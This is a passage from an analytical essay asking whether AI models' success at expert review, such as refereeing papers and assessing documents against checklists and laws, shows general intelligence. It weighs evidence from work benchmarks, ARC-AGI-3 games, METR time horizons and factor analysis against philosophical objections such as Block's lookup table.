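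A fairer test is whether the model's ratings are closer to the other experts' ratings than the ratings of the expert it would replace are. On 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. This is good evidence that the best models of 2025 could match these experts on this task, though the group included a law student and several graduates who had not qualified as lawyers.

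The experts disagreed with each other most about data and about accuracy and security. One excerpt on data describes a system that predicts traffic hazards. Outlying neighbourhoods have about 35% of the area's roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimates danger there. The developer measured the problem, partly corrected it and warned users about the rest. The experts scored this 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini scored it 3. One expert said the article has few "brightline requirements". Gemini explained that the developer had followed the required procedures without solving the underlying problem, and the third expert wrote something similar.

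The excerpts are in some ways easier to assess than real documentation. Each covers a single article, follows that article's structure and openly describes the faults, which a real company might leave out. In practice, an assessor also questions the developer's staff.

### Following criteria or judging cases

A sceptic can say that most of the thinking was done before the models started. The people who wrote the checklists decided which flaws matter and split them into answerable questions, and in RoB 2 they also specified how to combine the answers. A referee writing an open-ended review has to do all this alone. On this view, a model that matches experts on a checklist has shown that it can find passages and follow instructions, which is useful but no more general than a competent clerk's work. The near-perfect agreement on the easy STROBE items fits this view well.

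The reply is that applying criteria takes judgment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom *Closing the Loop* (2026) discusses, used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers a toy car or a tank on a war memorial, and more rules would only raise more such questions. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that words such as "reasonable" can't be broken down into well-defined factors, and that applying them takes common sense and knowledge of social norms. Similarly, nothing in the AI Act settles whether a warning makes up for poor data on the suburbs. Yet Gemini's rating was in line with the experts', even though nobody had adapted the model to this law.

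Two of Marino and colleagues' side experiments support the reply. When they withheld the text of the Act from GPT-4o, its kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.65, so the written criteria helped, but most of the agreement remained without them, perhaps because GPT-4o had learned the Act in training. They also tested two models that other researchers had trained on legal material, and both scored below every general-purpose model. Both were fairly small, so legal training may still be useful, but the result suggests that the skill comes largely from general ability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well both here and on the cancer papers, which is hard to explain by a skill specific to one checklist.

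The reply seems right about the vague items, and the sceptic seems right about the rest. A study could measure how much the checklist contributes by giving it, with the same documents, to educated adults with no training in the field. If they also matched the experts, the AI systems' success would be mostly due to the checklist. None of these studies included such a group.

Applying one rule is also easier than applying many at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on rules presented alone with their verdicts on the same rules in a full set. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the models tended to be more lenient with the full set. Context also affects experts' judgment, but a longer list of rules shouldn't make a clear violation acceptable.

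Matching a rule perfectly can even be a reason to doubt that a model has judgment. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. A woman badly hurt in a car accident was due $750,000 for pain and similar harms under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped this at $250,000, and the court had to decide which state's law applied. Some versions came with a clear rule, to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others came with a vague standard, to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both parties lived.

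GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, though the designers read the law as requiring it in 46%. They departed further from that reading under the vague standard. Posner and Saran point out that these departures may be legitimate discretion, or an attempt to do justice to an injured person, rather than error. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

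However, Posner and Saran found that some other models, including the older GPT-4o, avoided the cap much as the judges did. Avoiding it is probably not a sign of judgment, since that would mean GPT-4o has more judgment than GPT-5. An evaluator would need to know why a judge or a model departed from the rule, and whether they would do so again when that would be unjust.

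## Whether skill at review extends to other work

A research organisation that hired a journal's best referee could reasonably expect that person to plan a project, pick out the main finding in a set of results and learn unfamiliar software. If models that match expert reviewers have general intelligence, they should also be able to do work of this kind, and there are now enough results from other kinds of work to check whether they can.

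The review studies mostly used models from 2025 and early 2026, while many of the results below come from models released since September. The newer models are very probably better reviewers, so any failure at other work counts against the prediction, but their successes don't show that the older models could have done the same.

### A research group's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a high score on ordinary benchmarks can exaggerate what a model can do in a real job, because these benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and graders apply the same standards as for a person's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026)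 reports that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November, again with six models graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

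Work can average 82% with no passes because a draft can earn most of the marks and still need an employee to rewrite it. For example, a draft article might have accurate numbers, clear charts and sound methods but lead with the wrong finding.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The last two faults are surprising in a good reviewer, because referees are expected to tell authors when their first analysis isn't good enough or their main result isn't clear. The models may have these skills but not apply them to their own drafts unless told to. At AAAI-26, GPT-5 checked its own draft because the designers had made that a step in the process. But good employees reread their work without being told, which is part of what employers pay them for.

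The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Choosing the better of two pieces of work is a kind of review, so this bears directly on the argument from expert review. GPT-5 had already rated its own conference reviews much higher than the human ones, but nobody had established which were better. A model could judge other people's papers as well as an expert and still be a poor judge of its own writing.

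Epoch is one employer with a small set of tasks, and its staff are a demanding comparison. Plenty of intelligent people couldn't design its graphics, and probably no single employee does all the tasks. Failing some of them would be weak evidence against general intelligence, but failing all of them is stronger evidence. The result may not last long, though. The top score rose by 17 points in about a month, assuming the tasks and marking stayed the same. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

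### Research tasks at OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) draws on OpenAI researchers' everyday use of AI agents. It estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, yet OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

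Checking a training run is fairly close to expert review, because the agent reads the records of an experiment someone else set up and has to notice if something is wrong. Writing inference code, by contrast, requires the agent to produce something that works. A sceptic would expect a gap like the 54 percentage points between these two tasks if models were much better at judging work than at doing it.

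However, two types of task aren't enough to establish that pattern. Checks may be easier, because a run that has gone wrong often leaves obvious signs in the numbers. Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% would understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents, or overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail.

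### Games without instructions

Knowledge from training helps a model on both Epoch's and OpenAI's tasks. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, would want to see how a model performs on something unfamiliar. ARC Prize, the foundation behind his series of tests, made the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles to measure this.

Each puzzle is a small game in which the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of possible actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to work out by trial which cells form objects and how they respond, guess what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scoring compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number people needed when they first met the game. A score of 100% means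 finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

To set that baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. It used the median number of actions among those who finished each level. The median excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical person's performance.

Models that were good at expert review used to do very badly at the simple computer games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 roughly matched the best human referees in the test by Kim and colleagues, at least on the quality of individual criticisms. Their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A person who can referee a physics paper can presumably learn a simple computer game, but language models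 acquired the first skill well before the second. A good review was therefore poor evidence that a model could learn something new.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard test software, and 99.9% with a second version called the Provider Adapter. With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when a game runs long.

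Newer models do even better. The table combines figures up to 20 November from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-software scores in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard software | Software that keeps reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(ARC Prize's list does not name the software behind each score. For the other three models the listed figure matches the adapter's, so Fable's 97.7% probably comes from an adapter as well.)

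The gap between the columns seems to be mostly due to memory. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". On the games it solved both ways, it processed about half as much text with the adapter. Astra could evidently work out the games, but without its earlier reasoning it had to do so repeatedly.

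Some of the earlier failures may have had the same cause. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing the history affected GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings enabled, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder gives Sol's new overall score as 38.3%. However, tripling GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% would have raised it only to about 1.3%.

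People keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with the human players. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* similarly compares a test that forbids tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which is also the same for every company's model. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

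Which column applies to a reviewer depends on the job. Refereeing a paper in one sitting is closer to the adapter column. Reviewing a drug application that goes back and forth for two years is closer to the standard software column, because the reviewer has to decide which details to write down for someone who will have forgotten the rest. Models are clearly worse at this, although 81% is not a bad result.

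The games also help with a problem from AAAI-26, where people had designed the procedure that GPT-5 followed. In July, Zeng and colleagues also designed a procedure for models to follow. Their software made models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the software reached about 99% on the public games, but much of the credit belongs to the people who thought of the method.

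The adapter supplies memory but no method for playing the games. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for tracking objects, rules and unfinished plans. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. With the adapter and reasoning at the maximum setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that the model can work out for itself how to do an unfamiliar task, and none of the review studies provides such evidence.

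The games are still a narrow sample of unfamiliar tasks. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Developers have also known the format since March and may have trained their models on similar games, which Chollet would count as practice. OpenAI's score with the standard software rose from 7.78% in July (GPT-5.6) to 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra), but it isn't possible to tell from these scores how much of the rise came from practice. ARC Prize is developing a fourth test for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

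Success at one kind of puzzle doesn't guarantee success at another that looks similar. In the two ARC tests before ARC-AGI-3, the solver infers a rule from a few examples shown as still pictures. In November, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first test and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How often a model succeeds, and at how long a task

A model that can do a job once may not be able to do it reliably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

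A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table shows an invented model with h set to eight hours and b set to 1.

| Success rate required | Longest suitable task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

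People might fairly describe this hypothetical model as able to do a day's work, but an employer who needs it to be right 99% of the time can give it only five-minute jobs. Real models' success rates may fall more or less steeply as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's 46% success rate on its own research tasks allows a rough estimate of its agents' time horizons. If a typical task in that group takes a person three hours, the same curve puts the 50% horizon at about two and a half hours and the 80% horizon at just under 40 minutes. The agents succeeded much more often on training-run checks, so a single horizon hides large differences between kinds of work.

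The success rate an employer needs depends on how easily someone can recognise a failure. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of proving a theorem, and a computer can check each proof and discard the incorrect ones. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one correct proof more than 99.9% of the time. The 50% horizon is the useful one for this purpose, and even a lower success rate might be enough.

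A drug regulator has no such checker. If half of a model's reviews are bad and nobody can tell which half, the agency has to redo them all. At an 80% success rate, the agency could perhaps rely on the model for low-stakes parts of the job. The 80% horizon is therefore much closer to what a reviewer's job requires, though even 80% is too low for decisions about patients. The fairest standard would be how often human reviewers succeed at the same task, since they make mistakes too.

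Both horizons are probably rising. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Long tasks are difficult for any such method, because someone has to pay a specialist to spend days or weeks on each one to get a human time for comparison.

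### Whether one factor lies behind the scores

If a single ability explained models' success at mathematics, programming and science, a model that did well at one should do well at the others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks for this pattern in models, as Spearman did in schoolchildren's results.

The paper treats each model as a person taking tests and each benchmark as a test. The scores go into a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analysis rescales every column to the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A standard procedure then finds the weighted total that captures the most variation between models. This total is the first principal component, which the paper calls G, after Spearman's g.

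The table covers 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the cells are empty. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. With the benchmarks rescaled to contribute equally, the first component, G, accounted for 90% of the variation in these models' scores. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%. By this measure, models have a stronger general factor than humans do, and a defender of the argument from expert review could reasonably cite this result.

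Release dates explain part of G's 90% share. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated, but only because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything because developers built it to. When the paper removed the trend over time, G's share fell to 77%, which is still high. An earlier study of 591 models, which the paper cites, found 66%.

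The "fall" in the title is a drop in G's share of the variation between groups of models, grouped by release date. G accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. The paper attributes this drop to developers trying different designs instead of all building larger versions of much the same one. In a version of the analysis that used four benchmarks, G's share fell to 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

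That last group had only four models, too few to test whether the result was due to chance. No second factor was statistically significant in any group large enough to test. Correlations could also fall because of the benchmarks. Once every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are small and partly random, which weakens the correlations.

After subtracting G, the paper found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. It suggests that G hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But subtracting G would produce almost exactly this average anyway. G weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so a model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark has to be offset by lower scores on others. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts, their correlations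 will average about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic correlated with programming.

Even a strong G need not mean for models what g means for people. The models come from seven organisations that train on overlapping text and tune their models against the same published benchmarks. A company that can afford more computing power and better data will raise all its models' scores at once. The scores would then be correlated even if a model did arithmetic and science in separate ways. Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman, but it is more worrying here because the shared causes are known to exist.

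G also depends on which tests go into the table. The five core benchmarks are all short tasks with easily marked answers, and none resembles a review or a week of research. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that benchmark scores miss differences an employer would notice.

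A better test of the argument would add scores for expert review and for real work. Scientists could judge reviews written by about 30 models released within a few months of each other, as they did for three models in the study by Kim and colleagues. If, among models with similar general benchmark scores, the best reviewers were also the best at Epoch's tasks, then skill at review would predict something about other work that ordinary tests don't.

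### An uneven profile

The strongest evidence of breadth comes from mathematics. Faisal recounts that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

Nobody can dismiss results like these as retrieval or generic text, and the models behind them weren't built only for mathematics. ARC Prize's organisers, as paraphrased by Faisal, think the proofs and the games use the same abilities: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. But a drug application doesn't arrive as a formal problem, and the organisers add that AI can work exhaustively through open problems only once someone has formalised them.

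Models have also become good at many tasks that have little to do with proofs. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and test software. It also says the model takes about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, down from 75 for its predecessor.

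*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives perhaps the fairest short description of the result. Mollick defines AGI as AI that can match the majority of human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. When he asked it for the most impressive thing it could make, with no further guidance, it produced a video he considered roughly the work of a human expert. But he also finds that it falls well behind people in important areas of many tasks. These gaps are harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer simple errors and invented facts. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and so, as he says, most actual jobs.

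Each model also has its own strengths. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small compared with the gap between a model's best and worst kinds of work.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Mathematicians could not settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, while Epoch's staff routinely pick out the main finding from a set of results. One likely reason is that developers can most easily train models on tasks where a computer can confirm success, such as proofs and games. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can also check whether inference code works, and OpenAI's agents failed three-quarters of those tasks.

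Another likely reason is that some work depends on unwritten knowledge. Inference code has to fit a company's existing systems, and an Epoch article has to tell its readers something they will care about. In the journal comparison, GPT-5.2 faulted a physics paper for leaving out details that nobody in the field expects authors to publish. A new employee would also lack this knowledge, but would pick up much of it in the first few months. A model that starts each task from scratch has to get it from what the user supplies.

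AI models have trouble judging what is important, both in reviewing and in other work. Authors and reviewers at AAAI complained that the AI was poor at judging novelty and significance, and Epoch's graders found that models reused old ideas and missed the key findings. A model's reviews therefore predict something about how it will do elsewhere. It will probably be knowledgeable and thorough, but less dependable about what is important.

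## Whether matching an expert's output shows intelligence

Someone can accept every good result for the models, in reviewing and in other work, and still deny that the models are intelligent because they see the output as only a very good imitation. Philosophers were arguing about this long before language models existed, and the argument resumed in February 2026, when *Nature* published a comment claiming that machines already have general intelligence.

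### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argue in their comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They start from the common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They refine this to require sufficient breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. They use clear cases to show how much is sufficient. Humans have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it no matter how well it does arithmetic. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

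Johnson writes for the University of California that much of Chen and colleagues' case is that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond the human level. No individual person is perfect or has mastered everything, so they think it unfair to ask this of a machine. Duraisamy explains in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* that they also think the phrase "a human" can mislead, because nobody would meet a standard that combined the abilities of the best experts. An FDA letter sets this kind of combined standard because a team produces it, so a model could fall well short of the letter and still do better than any one specialist.

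Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a test in March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level takes gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level takes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. In February, Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third. (Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is an obvious candidate for it.)

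Chen and colleagues do not claim that any single test is decisive. People judge each other's intelligence without looking inside each other's heads. Instead, they write, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and the evidence accumulates. They think the same should apply to machines. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, like the four-step argument from expert review, but it draws on many kinds of task. A drug review that matched the regulator's would add one more piece of evidence at the expert level, and a bad review would weaken the argument only slightly.

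The comparison with other people leaves out some of the evidence used to judge them. A listener can quickly judge from a clever remark that a stranger is intelligent because the listener already knows that the stranger has a human brain, grew up among people and probably learned to talk in the usual way. Nobody has this background knowledge about a model, and several of the objections depend on its absence.

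### The look-up table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could hold any typed conversation of up to an hour without being intelligent. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Programmers write down every one in which one party's replies make sense, and the machine stores the list. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the user answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

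Block imagines a machine that looks up each reply among those its programmers wrote in advance. It would never say anything foolish, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. A similar machine could review drug applications. Its programmers would write an excellent critique of every possible application, and the machine would look up the right one.

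Block concludes that good output isn't sufficient for intelligence, because how a system produces the output also matters. He allows that Martians whose minds took quite different steps from ours could be fully intelligent, and so could a machine that people had equipped with general methods of learning and solving problems. But the table isn't intelligent, in his view, because it only repeats other people's thinking. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until somebody finds out how he does it. A model that finds the FDA's letter online and paraphrases it would also be repeating other people's thinking.

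Tim Maudlin used the table to argue against Chen and colleagues in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He agrees that people attribute intelligence by inference to the best explanation, but argues that the inference should use all the available information, including where the output came from. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a clever answer is good evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person without a phone, but weaker evidence when it comes from a machine that engineers built.

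The usual objection, which Block himself considers, is that the table could never exist. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation has room for 100 of them, the number of possible strings is (10^15)^100, or 10^1,500, far more than there are particles in the universe. The table of drug reviews would be even bigger. At one bit per letter, a low estimate for English, a summary of only 1,000 words could take about 2^5,000 forms, which is again roughly 10^1,500, and a real application is much longer.

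In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants that a machine could conceivably pass a conversation test by looking up memorised replies, so passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible, passing can provide statistical proof that the machine isn't doing this. According to *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), his later calculations show that the laws of physics prevent a memorising machine from passing a Turing test longer than a few seconds.

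Success on new inputs supports the same conclusion. Even if a table covered one in every thousand possible drug applications, it would have a one-in-a-billion chance of covering three picked at random. A model that writes good, specific reviews of three new applications is almost certainly not looking up whole reviews.

A system could also match expert reviewers by storing thousands of common flaws, recognising the features that usually go with each, and adapting the wording to the document. This would take far less space than a lookup table and would succeed on most new applications. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make a similar criticism of models' solutions to open mathematical problems, which they attribute mainly to fast search and recombination of existing techniques. That explanation is harder to defend since the proof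 of the Riemann hypothesis. But they are right that success on new inputs doesn't by itself show abstract thought. They cite pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them.

Maudlin replies that the argument from size misses the point, because the table is meant to show that a system with no intelligence can produce the right output. That leaves open how big such a system has to be. Maudlin thinks language models show that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe.

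Maudlin is right that good output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. The lookup table is plainly unintelligent because people wrote all its replies beforehand. Nobody wrote the model's critique of a new drug application, so Maudlin needs some other reason to class the model with the table.

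It is also debatable whether the table is unintelligent. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) points out that people would not have to write the table. If someone had a program that modelled a human mind, another program could convert it into a table. The table would be an optimised version of the original, so McDermott thinks anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the table with them too. Block could reply that this table only repeats the original program's answers. On either view, whether the table counts as intelligent depends on where its entries came from, which supports Maudlin's claim that the origin of an output is evidence.

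### What the process shows

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, offers the kind of reason that Maudlin needs. People designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do without also attributing intelligence to them. For human behaviour, no explanation other than intelligence is available. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its cognitive behaviour.

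People might fail this test too. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a drug reviewer does in terms of nerve cells, the reviewer would be no less intelligent. A complete explanation in terms of parts can be true alongside one in terms of knowledge and reasoning. "Predicting the next token" also describes the task that developers first set a model in training. It explains little about how the trained model predicts that an expert would next object to the control group. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

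Researchers have begun to study how models produce their output. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), who has co-written reviews of this research, points to studies of the circuits inside models. Some explain how a model picks up a new pattern from the user's request. Others suggest that models can plan before they write. These studies give direct evidence about process, which the commenter thinks is very hard to explain as mere blending of training examples. They are still far from explaining how a model reviews a drug application.

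Chen and colleagues can accept evidence of this kind. They call intelligence a functional property that can exist in different materials, and Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects, including other mental states. A functionalist can therefore agree that the table is unintelligent, because it has hardly any inner states to play those roles. But anyone who gives this answer has to look for the right inner states in models, and good behaviour is only indirect evidence of them.

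Differences in process also tend to show up in behaviour with the right test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models answered confidently. Comparing only the ratings would not have revealed this difference. Newer models may be better at handling weak evidence.

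The equivalent test for a drug reviewer is to change one fact and see which objections change. Suppose a model objects that a quarter of the patients in one arm of a trial dropped out. The evaluator then edits the application to say that the investigators traced nearly all of those patients and that their results were no different from the other patients'. A reviewer who understands why dropouts matter will withdraw or soften the objection, while a system that has only learned that dropouts go with objections will probably repeat it.

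### Reasons that nobody writes down

Brian Leiter raised a different objection on Leiter Reports, which he runs. He reports that law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. (GPT-5 fits this description, since it applied the stated rule in all 200 runs of a case on which real judges split.) Models learn from judges' written opinions, which give only the legally relevant facts and the doctrines. According to legal realists, judges in at least some cases also act on views about economic and social policy, political preferences and other norms that they never mention. Leiter concludes that models have no access to these reasons.

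A drug regulator's published reviews may be incomplete in a similar way. Suppose two companies submit equally weak evidence. The agency refuses one drug but approves the other on condition that the company runs another trial, because its staff trust the second company to finish the trial and remember that the first abandoned one years ago. The refusal letter lists only the weaknesses in the evidence. A model could match every item in the letter without being able to identify why the agency treated the two companies differently. The letters don't show how often this happens, but when it does, a model that matches the letter has reproduced the agency's public reasons and not the judgment behind its decision.

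A commenter replied to Leiter that this seems like "a consequence of ignorance, not unintelligence". This is a good reply, because a brilliant cardiologist who had just joined the FDA wouldn't know which companies the staff distrust either. Leiter answered that the models are less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing, and that he considers them mimics of intelligence in any case. The first part of his answer seems to confuse intelligence with inside knowledge.

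Leiter's premise is also too strong. Judges may leave their real reasons out of their opinions, but legal realists have written about those reasons at length, and developers can train models on that writing. If judges bend a rule whenever the injured person is sympathetic, the pattern will also appear in the facts and outcomes of their cases, even if they never admit it in an opinion. Another commenter thought developers could train a model to decide more as a realist would expect, if they wanted one.

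An experiment could separate ignorance from lack of intelligence. An evaluator would give a model and an outside expert the same applications, ask both to predict the agency's decisions, and then tell both what the staff knew but didn't write down. If the model's predictions improve as much as the expert's, the model only lacked information. If the expert's predictions improve and the model's don't, the model can't use the information, which is much closer to a lack of intelligence.

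Part of Leiter's objection still holds despite this. An intelligent person who read several hundred opinions might begin to suspect that the stated reasons didn't explain the results. If a model was given the same opinions and its output never raised that possibility, it would lack some of that person's intelligence as well as facts.

### Goals, a body and a stake in the outcome

Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals, and that even AI agents typically act only after a user has given them a task. They deny that this counts against intelligence, because an oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would be intelligent despite having no initiative. They hold that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

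Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this is much too quick. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals when the situation is new, and pursue them flexibly. A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that in a truly open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. If the user does this instead, the general intelligence belongs to the user, and the system is a versatile tool. The same commenter rejects the comparison with the Oracle of Delphi, because people believed that a god's purposes lay behind its answers.

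But human drug reviewers don't choose their final goals either; Congress and the FDA do. Reviewers choose how to meet those goals, by deciding which study to doubt, when to ask for more data and when to stop looking. Models now make some choices of this kind. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-6 Astra had to work out what counted as winning before it could plan. A model's ability to review a drug application intelligently doesn't seem to depend on whether it would ever want to review one without being asked. According to one reply on Leiter Reports, companies prefer models without independent goals, since a product that developed its own would be a safety risk.

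The objection is stronger when the user has also made the intermediate choices. In OpenAI's gene therapy task, for example, the user had already decided which evidence to focus on.

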